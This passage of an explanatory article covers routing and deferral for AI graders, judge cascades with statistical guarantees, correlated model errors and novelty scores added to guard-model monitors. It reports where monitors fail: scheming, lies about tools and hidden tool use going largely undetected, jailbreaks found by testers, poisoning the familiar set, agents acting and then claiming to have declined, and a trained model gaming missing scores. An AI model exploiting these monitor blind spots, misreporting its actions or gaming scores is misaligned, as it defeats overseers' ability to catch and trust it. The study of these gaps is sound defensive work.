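With these invented figures, the slangy lease question would pass separate tests for novelty (0.8% is below 1.4%) and accuracy (93% is above 90%), but accepting it would be slightly worse than sending it for review. Franc and colleagues recommend combining a score that detects outside inputs with one that detects likely errors. In their synthetic example, the systems had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of outside ones. The combination had an error rate of 13.3% on accepted familiar inputs, versus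 15.7% for the outside-input score alone. The error score alone couldn't meet both limits.

### Selective classification and learning to defer

Developers often find it hard to say how bad each outcome is, so they may instead limit how many inputs the system can reject. Selective classification minimises errors on the accepted inputs within that limit, which sets a minimum coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem by adding a penalty for each accepted input that comes from outside the known domains. It also shows that a threshold on the largest domain probability can fail at this extended task wherever the threshold is set, because a router computes that probability as if every input belonged to a known domain.

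Both approaches so far treat a rejection as the end of the matter. Learning to defer also models what happens next, including the reviewer's own errors. Suppose a person costs 1 per question and is wrong on 5% of familiar questions and 10% of out-of-domain ones. A general evaluator costs 0.1 and is wrong on 10% and 20%. If a wrong verdict on an out-of-domain question costs 50, the expected costs are

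law grader: 0.3 + 49.7q

general evaluator: 1.1 + 9q

person: 1.5 + 4.5q

The law grader is cheapest when q is below about 2.0%, the general evaluator from there to 8.9%, and the person above that, so a single threshold isn't enough once the system has several places to send a question. A person who is less accurate than the grader on ordinary law questions makes the system worse by reviewing them, even if the review is free.

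### Trust or Escalate

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built an evaluator of this kind with a statistical guarantee. Each judge is a language model that reads a question and two responses and predicts which response most people would prefer. If a judge's confidence is too low, the question goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge is also unsure, the system abstains.

Jung and colleagues estimate the judge's confidence with a method they call simulated annotators. They show the judge a few preferences from one human annotator and ask it to predict the next one, then repeat this with other annotators' preferences and average the predicted probabilities. If five such prompts give response A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.62.

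With GPT-4 as the judge on a set of chat responses, this method cut the average gap between confidence and agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones rose from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the improvement probably came from averaging over several varied prompts, because when Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the gap was still only 0.113 and the AUROC was 0.705. They credit the simulation of different people's preferences, which seems to explain only a small part of the gain.

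They then set the confidence threshold using about 500 questions with human verdicts. They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on questions above it, and compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They lower the threshold step by step and stop when the bound exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the bound has 90% confidence. If the judge disagrees with people on 4 of the 100 questions above one threshold, the bound is 7.8%, so the threshold passes. If it disagrees on 12 of the 150 questions above a lower threshold, the observed rate is 8% but the bound is 11.6%, so they keep the earlier threshold.

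For a cascade, they calibrate each judge on the questions that earlier judges declined to judge. With three judges, each has at most a 0.1/3 chance of exceeding the limit, so the chance that any of them does is at most 10%. The cascade in the table runs from Mistral-7B, a small model, through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The last column shows the share of 1,000 random splits of the data in which agreement with people reached the target.

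| Task and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat responses, 85% | GPT-4 on everything | 100% | 0% |
| Chat responses, 85% | GPT-4 when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
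| Chat responses, 85% | Calibrated cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

On chat responses, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but the savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With one per judge and a target of 80%, the cascade cost 21.5% as much as asking GPT-4 once about every question. With five per judge and a target of 85%, it cost 2.85 times as much and left 37% of the questions without a verdict. An operator would have to count those as human work or missing data.

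*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to more than two responses. Its method first finds a shortlist that very probably contains the response people prefer, then picks one or abstains.

### Inputs unlike the calibration data

The guarantee covers new questions drawn from the same source as the calibration questions. Jung and colleagues relaxed this condition slightly by calibrating on responses from some AI models and testing on responses from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 90% target was only 31.8%. But the questions came from the same chat service, so the test provides little evidence of how the cascade would perform on a subject missing from calibration.

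For the three graders, average agreement can also hide failures on out-of-domain questions. Suppose 2% of accepted questions are out-of-domain and the judges are right on half of them. If agreement on the rest is 90%, overall agreement is 89.2%, close to the promised level. The judges' confidence may not reveal these failures either, because it seems to reflect how debatable a question is. On questions where the cascade abstained, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on questions it judged. If every judge misread a machine-learning question in the same way, the question would look easy.

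Even on familiar data, a developer should check the success rate, meaning the share of runs that meet the target. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with newer judges and a target of 85%. With simulated annotators, one cascade met the target in about 90% of runs on two datasets, 73.6% on summaries and 46.9% on a dataset about helpful and harmless responses. Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, and their learned score raised the lowest figure to 51.6%. But a procedure that stops at its first failed threshold is valid even with a poor score, which should reduce coverage without changing the success rate. Something else in the setup probably contributed.

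In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified abstention on larger changes in the data, including requests that none of the offered options covered. They aimed to keep the error rate among answered inputs below 10%. When they used their learned risk score to decide when to abstain, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. When they used the largest probability instead, with the same certification, it exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 tests. The certificate has 90% confidence, so two or three failures would be unsurprising even without any change in the data. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for changes the system hasn't seen.

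The system also used the stricter of two certified thresholds when an input was far from every known group, but this made little difference. The risk score did not include distance because the system often got distant inputs wrong under some changes but handled them easily under others. Slangy lease questions pose the same problem for a router.

### When the stronger model makes the same mistake

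Escalating to another model helps only if that model is right where the earlier one was wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language-model judges that cost 16 to 357 times as much. On each classifier's most confident errors, as measured against human labels, the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time and the Decider's 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, those rates would have been 50.3% and 47.9%.

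Some of those apparent errors may come from noisy human labels or from rating conventions that the judges never saw, and a system that escalates only doubtful cases wouldn't escalate confident errors anyway. The second objection doesn't apply to the results for whole cascades. The cascades saved money, but even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, they were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. With each vendor's more expensive model as the fallback, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

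*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. A fallback model from a different developer is therefore sensible, but the evaluator's developer should measure how often the fallback repeats the router's and graders' mistakes.

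Adding judges has a similar limit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors among ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions, both would be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent, but on 7.4% with a correlation of 0.21 (0.04 + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8). Averaging ten equally correlated votes reduces random error only as much as averaging about 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)).

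Reading models' internal values instead of their written answers doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied pairs of overseer models judging the same claims. Classifiers trained on the models' internal values lowered the share of false claims that both overseers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This improvement came from greater accuracy, since the classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

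Shared errors can change which action is best. In the cost example, the general evaluator was wrong on 20% of out-of-domain questions. If the legal vocabulary that misleads the router also misleads the general evaluator, and it is wrong on 60% of the questions that reach it, its cost becomes 1.1 + 29q. It then never has the lowest cost, and the best choice switches directly from the law grader to a person once q passes about 2.7%.

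Combining models can still reduce errors when the models make different mistakes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, used two guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, and trained a router to send only hard prompts to the larger one. In one test with two versions of Llama Guard, *SafeRoute* took 25.2 seconds and had an F1 score of 0.785, compared with 50.8 seconds and 0.768 for the large model alone. It could beat the large model because the small one was right on some prompts that the large one got wrong. But it missed 32% of the unsafe prompts, and on another dataset its F1 was 0.765, below the large model's 0.789.

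### Asking before acting

Asking the user can supply information that even a stronger model lacks. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email or changing a record. The model chooses between executing the action, asking the user and refusing. It is meant to refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, and to ask about acceptable actions whose purpose or target is unclear.

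The model gives each choice a probability. If refusing has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it executes the action when

p(execute) / [p(execute) + p(ask)] ≥ τ

and asks when the ratio is lower. With probabilities of 0.5 for executing, 0.4 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, the ratio is 0.56, so the model executes the action at τ = 0.5 and asks at τ = 0.68. An operator can therefore demand more caution without retraining. The setting that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. No value of τ can override a refusal.

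Chen and colleagues trained Safety Sentry on several workplace services and used another, the email service Mailu, only for testing. The table compares Safety Sentry with Claude Opus 4.7, which had instructions but no training on the task.

| Test | Model | Correct choices | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar services | Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
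| Familiar services | Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Mailu | Safety Sentry | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Mailu | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Safety Sentry's lead shrank from 18 points to 4.5 on Mailu, the new service, so much of its original advantage probably came from knowing the services and the labelling scheme. The percentages fit a test of 198 cases, which would make the remaining lead only nine cases. Safety Sentry's errors moved mostly in the safer direction, as unnecessary questions more than tripled while unapproved actions rose by about half. It also refused 93.5% of the actions it should have refused. These results are decent evidence that a learned rule for asking can carry over to a related service, but Mailu is still workplace software with the same three choices.

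General-purpose agents are less reliable at stopping when a task is flawed than at completing a sound one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory instructions. An agent had to complete the sound task and decline or query the flawed one, so always acting or always refusing scored zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but only 59.1% of the flawed ones.

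Newer models may do better, but greater capability alone might not close the gap. Within the same model, success on one half of a pair hardly predicted success on the other, and some model families had improved at acting while getting worse at abstaining. The models averaged 67% on pairs where the flaw was a missing tool, but only 28% where the evidence conflicted. A question with no suitable grader is more like the missing-tool case, at least when the agent can see that the tool is missing. The machine-learning question is harder because the law grader looks suitable.

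On the flawed tasks, agents stopped without explaining why in 17.8% of runs. In another 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have declined it. For example, some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An evaluator could fail in the same way if the law grader returned a 9 with a note that the question was outside its field. A training program that reads only the number would still use the 9. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the question is within the grader's field before it releases a score, and it has to return "no verdict" as a separate value that other programs can recognise.

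### The four actions for the three graders

| Action | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The system can do without this score | Missing scores bias the results |
| Fall back | The general evaluator has done well on varied outside questions | It repeats the router's mistake |
| Ask | The sender has a detail that would settle the domain | Delay, or a misleading reply |
| Escalate | A wrong score would do serious or lasting harm | Overloaded or inattentive reviewers |

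Abstaining suits a training run with thousands of other examples, but the developer has to decide how to handle the missing scores. If the program replaces each one with an average score of 6, a bad answer that deserves a 2 gains four points whenever it goes ungraded. An AI system in training could then learn to produce answers that the router can't place. Leaving those examples out avoids rewarding this. The developer should also report coverage, the share of questions that were graded, beside any average score, since the average describes only those questions.

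Asking the sender helps with an ambiguous question like "What does this term mean?", which could come from a lease or a machine-learning paper. Suppose the question has a 30% chance of being out-of-domain, asking adds a loss of 0.2, and the reply always settles the domain. The system then uses the law grader for familiar questions and a person for the others, for an average loss of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.21. Sending every such question straight to a person gives an average loss of 2.85. Asking doesn't help with the question about the penalty term, which is already clear, because a reply would only confirm that no grader fits. The evaluator also can't ask when it is scoring old conversations, and a sender who disguised a question can disguise the reply too.

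The hospital question needs none of the four actions if the system can send it to both the law and finance graders. For the machine-learning question, falling back to a general evaluator is reasonable if tests show that it handles such questions well. Otherwise the question should go to someone who knows machine learning, not to a lawyer, even though the router ranked law first.

An escalated question should therefore come with an explanation of why the router flagged it, because a question that matches no domain well needs a different reviewer from one that matches two domains almost equally. The reviewer also needs the full original question and answer, any earlier exchanges they depend on, and an explanation of how the score will be used. Safety Sentry sends a written reason and a specific question with each request for approval. This takes 1.57 seconds per action, compared with 0.15 seconds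 for a guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", but the user doesn't have to work out what the problem is. It may be better to hide the law grader's score until the reviewer has chosen their own, so that a confident 9 doesn't influence the decision.

### Reviewers' time and attention

Human review has a fixed capacity. In the earlier example, the router flagged 535 of 10,000 questions. If that many arrive each day and reviewers can handle 300, 1,175 questions will be waiting after five days, which is almost four days of work. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each reviewer in each period, because a workload that reviewers can handle over a month can still be too much for them on a particular day.

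*QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook simulates its content moderation queues to help plan staffing, with separate queues for different kinds of jobs, such as hate speech in a particular market. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) criticises the common practice of sending posts to review whenever a predicted harm score passes a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't account for the length of the queue or what the classifier could learn from a reviewer's decision.

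The system can account for the queue by raising the penalty for using a person's time as the queue fills. In the example with three evaluators, doubling that penalty from 1 to 2 raises the threshold for choosing a person from q = 8.9% to 31%. The general evaluator takes the questions in between. The law grader's limit stays at 2.0%, so it gets no extra unfamiliar questions when the queue is full. If the general evaluator misses the same unfamiliar questions as the router, the system should hold the overflow without a score, so that nobody can get unfamiliar questions accepted by flooding the queue.

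When reviewers can't read everything, they should start with the questions where a review helps most, which aren't always the ones with the highest novelty scores. A strange question can wait if nobody will use the evaluator's score for it. The operator should still reserve some reviews for the random checks recommended earlier.

Reviewers also make mistakes that depend on the system around them. Chen and colleagues, citing human-factors research, some of it from the 1990s, warn that frequent requests for confirmation lead people to ignore alarms and to trust the machine too readily. They didn't measure whether this happened with Safety Sentry. In the earlier router example with an FPR95 of 60%, only 7.5% of flags are right, so a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it is correct 92.5% of the time, and overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem. An operator can check for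 this by adding known out-of-domain questions to the queue and measuring the share that reviewers miss, then using that rate in place of the 10% error assumed above for a person.

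## Novelty detection inside systems that monitor AI models

A developer can also use novelty scores to support a guard model, which labels conversations with an AI model as safe or unsafe. A guard model learns from examples of known harms, so it has a weakness much like the router's. When a conversation contains a kind of harm missing from its training data, the guard model still returns a score, which may be low.

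The guard model's score estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, while a novelty score measures how much it differs from the training data, regardless of harm. A new kind of deception may get a high novelty score, but so may a harmless chat in a language that the training data lacked. A monitor that uses both scores can catch some harms the guard model misses, but it also flags some conversations only because they are unusual.

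### Testing monitors on failures they haven't seen

Existing guard models have been trained on so much safety data that testers can rarely be sure a failure is new to the models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training their own monitors on restricted data and testing them on known failures left out of that data. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

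The guard models train on about 85,000 conversations. A language model wrote the responses at different levels of harmfulness, and another model's ratings divided them into safe and unsafe. The seven held-out kinds of failure are:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- lies about tools, such as telling the user that a failed call succeeded
- hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's data to someone else
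- insecure code
- scheming, where the model's reasoning mentions that it may be under test and plans for harm later
- extreme sycophancy, which means endorsing whatever the user believes
- attempts to control what the user does

The first four failures involve unusual prompts, while in the last three only the responses are new. A language model checked samples of the training data for each held-out failure. It usually found matches in less than 1% of the samples, and most of those matches were mistakes by the checker. The underlying models' pretraining data probably described many of these failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because guard models mostly learn what counts as unsafe from later training.

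Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test. The test then measures recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags.

### Adding the two scores

The combined monitor uses a weighted sum:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_novelty(x)

The weight λ is needed because the scores have very different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so they need no examples of the held-out failures.

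Suppose λ is 0.1, and the thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations are 0 for the guard score and 5 for the combined score.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | −4 | 60 | 2 |
| Familiar and harmful | 3 | 60 | 9 |
| New kind of deception | −2 | 90 | 7 |
| Harmless, in a new language | −4 | 100 | 6 |

The guard model alone flags only the second conversation. The combined monitor also catches the deception, but it flags the harmless conversation in a new language too.

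Adding the scores lets moderate evidence of both kinds trigger a flag, as in the rule by Franc and colleagues that adds an error term and a novelty term. But the sum can miss a harmful conversation if its distance is unusually low. For example, a harmful conversation with a guard score of 0.5 and a distance of 40 would get a combined score of 4.5 and pass, although the guard model alone would have flagged it. A developer can prevent this by also applying the guard model's own threshold, which adds some false alarms. Keeping the scores separate also helps the developer decide how to respond to a flag, because a conversation that looks harmful may need blocking, while one that only looks strange may need a second look.

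### How much the novelty scores helped

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The ensemble column uses the highest score from five guard models.

| Test conversations | Guard model | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
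| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
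| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both novelty scores raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. The published average includes familiar kinds of harm, which every monitor in the table catches about 90% of the time. On the seven held-out kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so even the best of these monitors missed about three in five cases of these harms.

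A developer could get a similar gain by accepting more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues let the guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average recall rose to 44.1%. The combination with both scores reached 50.2% at that setting, so novelty scores still helped. At a stricter rate of 0.5%, they added less than 2 percentage points.

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members' scores were highly correlated. Taking the highest of five scores also increases the scores of some safe conversations, which raises the threshold. Using the highest score helps only if the models disagree more about unfamiliar harms than about familiar safe conversations. An ensemble built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better than a single model, at 33.5% compared with 32.0%.

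### Failures that almost no method caught

The monitors missed almost all insecure code and lies about tools, and did little better on hidden tool use. The combination with both novelty scores flagged 0.7% of the lies about tools, compared with 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Every method in the study flagged less than 15% of each of these three kinds.

Perplexity can miss tool failures partly because it averages over the whole conversation. In one example, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza, and the assistant calls the only tool it has, a mortgage calculator. Very few of the tokens are surprising. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 2, and the wrong tool call raises ten of them from 2 to 8. The average rises only to 2.06, and perplexity rises from 7.4 to 7.8. Sycophantic replies are easier to detect because flattery makes many tokens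 unusual. Scoring short stretches of text separately might help detect tool failures, but it would also give each safe conversation more chances to trigger a false alarm.

Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the internal values of a larger guard model, where familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. The distance gave the largest relative improvements on failures far from this line, but those improvements started from almost zero. Recall on insecure code, for example, rose from 0.0% to 3.2%. Many other held-out failures lay close to the familiar conversations, probably because the guard model had discarded distinctions its task didn't require, much like the narrow image classifiers that Yang and colleagues studied.

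Training on more kinds of failure helped only sometimes. Feng and colleagues trained one guard model on six of the held-out kinds and tested it on the seventh. They compared its recall with the share caught by at least one of six other guard models, each trained on just one of those six kinds. If the single model did much better, the variety itself must have helped. The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the results were similar on most kinds. The comparison somewhat favours the six models, since each has its own 1% false alarm rate and together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations.

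### Does a larger guard model do better?

With Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor that used both novelty scores had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The perplexity score requires a second small language model in addition to the monitor, but the two together are still far smaller than the guard model.

The Gemma results don't repeat this. The smallest Gemma monitor, with 2 billion parameters, reached 34.8% with both novelty scores, while the largest guard model, with 27 billion, reached 40.4% without them. Adding both scores to the largest model raised its result by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings suited that model poorly. Novelty scores seem to take little extra compute and to be worth testing, but it isn't safe to assume that they can replace a larger guard model.

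### Harmless but unfamiliar conversations

Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to measure how often each monitor raises false alarms on unfamiliar ones. They kept each monitor's threshold at the level that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| Guard + prompted uncertainty | 1.1% | 41.2% |
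| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% | 44.8% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly every Swahili conversation. On a service with 10,000 safe conversations a day, 1% of them in Swahili, it would flag about 99 of the 9,900 familiar conversations and 98 of the 100 in Swahili, so the unfamiliar language would roughly double the number of false alarms.

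The guard model's 0.0% is less reassuring than it looks, because the model also flagged 0.0% of the insecure code. It may give low scores to much of what it hasn't seen. The prompted uncertainty score comes from a language model that estimates how sure it is that a conversation follows a written set of principles. This score raised recall by a smaller amount and produced very few Swahili false alarms, but it slightly lowered recall on the smallest Qwen model.

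Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis distance cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing average recall. It may seem odd that so few examples could matter among tens of thousands. The distance divides by how much familiar conversations vary in each direction, and if they hardly vary in the "Swahili" direction, even 20 examples change that a lot. If being in Swahili adds D to a conversation's squared distance, and the developer adds n such conversations to N familiar ones, the addition falls to roughly

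D / (1 + nD/N)

With D = 6,400, n = 20 and N = 40,000, it falls to about 1,500. (This assumes that Swahili shifts every conversation in the same direction by the same amount.)

Because the detector now treats the whole direction as normal, harmful Swahili conversations would also look more familiar. Catching them would depend mostly on a guard model that never trained on Swahili. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to measure this risk. An attacker might send harmless conversations of some unusual kind, wait for reviewers to approve them as training data, and then send harmful ones of the same kind. Before adding examples to the familiar set, a developer should check that the guard model can recognise harm in conversations of that kind.

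### A deployed monitor with two stages

AI companies run monitors in stages because having a large model check every message closely would take too much computation. OpenAI's 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes a monitor that covers two areas of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. In the first stage, fast classifiers check whether a message concerns either area. Some use the text and others, on two of the three models, use the model's internal values. If any classifier flags the message, a second model, called a "safety reasoner", decides where the response falls in a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high.

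OpenAI had already used a two-stage system for GPT-5 in 2025, and it kept the GPT-5.6 design for GPT-6 Astra. The cybersecurity version in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) works the same way.

The first stage is a router whose default answer is "neither". This avoids the three-grader router's problem of forcing every input into a domain, but the opposite mistake becomes serious. If a request for help with an attack reads like ordinary debugging, the topic classifiers may pass over it, and the safety reasoner never sees it. The overall recall is

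R = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of dangerous messages that the first stage passes on, and r₂ is the share of those that the second stage catches.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall for the two stages together, on a test set that it made deliberately difficult.

| Area | Overall | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

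The figures don't show which stage caused the misses. Since neither r₁ nor r₂ can exceed 1, each must be at least 80.6% on the cybersecurity test. If the two were equal, each would be about 90%. An operator would need to know which stage is weaker to choose a remedy. Fixing the first stage requires broader topic classifiers, which also send more harmless messages to the second stage. Fixing the second requires better judgement on the messages it already receives.

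The overall figures are higher than those for prompts or responses, so they probably count a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either part. If so, the two checks tend to miss the same cybersecurity conversations. Together they miss 19.4%, whereas they would miss only about 5% (0.251 × 0.202) if their misses were independent. Checking the response as well as the prompt therefore helps much less than the separate miss rates suggest.

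A fixed test set also can't show how well the monitor would hold up against someone trying to defeat it. OpenAI reports that in every round of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute found, often within hours, cybersecurity jailbreaks that worked across many requests. The testers could see the safety reasoner's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

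OpenAI's other protections include training the model to refuse and reviewing accounts that its monitors flag often, sometimes by hand. Account review offers limited help when the first stage misses a message, because an unflagged message adds nothing to the account's record. A developer of such a system could also send the second stage the most unusual messages that the topic classifiers don't flag. If the classifiers flag 20,000 of a million messages, adding the most novel 1% of the rest would increase the number of messages the second stage checks by about half. MOOD suggests that this would catch some new kinds of attack but few that look like routine tool use or code.

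### Auditing what the system accepts

Reviewing flagged inputs shows how many flags are correct, but not how many out-of-domain inputs the system accepted. In the earlier example with an FPR95 of 60%, the three-grader router flags 535 of 10,000 questions. Reviewers find that 40 of these are out-of-domain, but they can't tell from the 535 that another 60 went to an unfit grader. If the detector got worse and flagged fewer out-of-domain questions, the shorter review queue might even look like an improvement.

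People can estimate those misses by checking a random sample of accepted inputs, as in the system by Yamada and colleagues, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If they audited 500 of the 9,465 accepted questions, they would find about three of the 60 misses and estimate a total of 57. The usual 95% interval for that total is about 12 to 166 misses, so the router's catch rate could be from 19% to 77%. In ten days of such audits, they would find about 32 misses and could narrow the range to between 32% and 49%, as long as the traffic stayed the same. Even if they found no misses in 300 questions, the true miss rate among accepted questions could be as high as 1%, or about 95 of the 9,465.

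Auditors can get a slightly more precise estimate by checking unusual inputs more often. Suppose the 1,000 accepted questions with the highest novelty scores contain 40 of the misses, and the other 8,465 contain 20. Auditing 250 from each group, and counting each miss in the first group 4 times and each in the second about 34 times, lowers the standard error of the estimate from 33 to 28. The second group still needs auditing because some failures look familiar, and only a sample that includes familiar-looking inputs can find them. In MOOD, for example, the best monitor rated lies about tools as less unusual than ordinary conversations.

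The same method works for a staged monitor. The operator can estimate r₁ by sending a random sample of the messages that the topic classifiers did not flag to the safety reasoner and to people. People need to see at least part of the sample, because the reasoner may miss the same disguises as the classifiers. Dangerous messages are so rare that a random sample might contain none, so the operator should also plant known examples in the traffic and count how many reach the second stage.

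### From reviewed inputs to a new domain

Developers can use reviewers' decisions to improve the system. If the router flagged a lease question only because of its slang, the developer can add the question to the law training data. The developer can use an isolated chess question as a "none" example. But if reviewers keep seeing machine-learning questions, it may be worth adding a machine-learning grader to the existing three.

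In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that this might take few labels. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to choose the better of two responses by writing out a discussion between several imagined evaluators. The training discussions came from a panel of larger models. In one example, a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take four hours, and both responses say 16 hours. One panel member points out that both are wrong because the shirts dry at the same time, and the panel calls it a tie.

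To specialise this judge, a developer collects human verdicts on pairs of responses from the new domain and has the panel discuss each pair. The developer keeps the discussions that reach the same verdict as the humans and uses 200 to 500 of them to train a small add-on to the judge's weights. This training took about five minutes on eight powerful processors.

| Benchmark | Before specialising | After specialising |
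|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (difficult reasoning, mathematics and code) | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench (subtle differences in content) | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE (human preferences in many languages) | 45.6% | 46.7% |

The gains were modest but consistent. Even 200 examples helped, and using more than 500 added little. However, Qian and colleagues simulated new domains with datasets related to each benchmark, and the judge was already fairly good at most of them. A subject the judge understands poorly might need many more examples.

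The method can also require more human labels than it produces training examples, because it discards every discussion that reaches the wrong verdict. On PPE, the panel of larger models agreed with people only 46.3% of the time. At that rate, keeping 500 discussions would take about 1,080 labels. Discarding the wrong verdicts also removes the pairs that are hardest for the panel, which may be the ones a specialist most needs to learn.

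Qian and colleagues don't address how a system would notice that it needs a new domain, so the detector and the reviewers have to do this. The router catches 40 out-of-domain questions in every 10,000 it receives. If half of those are about machine learning, collecting 300 machine learning questions requires processing 150,000 questions and reviewing about 8,000 flags. Someone who knows machine learning then has to judge the answers. To save time, a developer could write extra questions or take them from public collections, though these may differ in style from real users' questions.

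Flagged questions are also a biased sample of the new domain, because they are the ones the detector could easily identify as unfamiliar. The detector accepted the question about the penalty term because it looked like a law question. Audits of accepted inputs turn up similar questions, and the developer should include some of them in both the new grader's training data and its test.

The developer should compare the new grader with the general evaluator on questions neither has seen, and add the domain only if the new grader is clearly better. The developer then needs to retrain the router with four domains and check its old "none" examples for machine-learning questions, which would now teach the router to reject questions it has a grader for.
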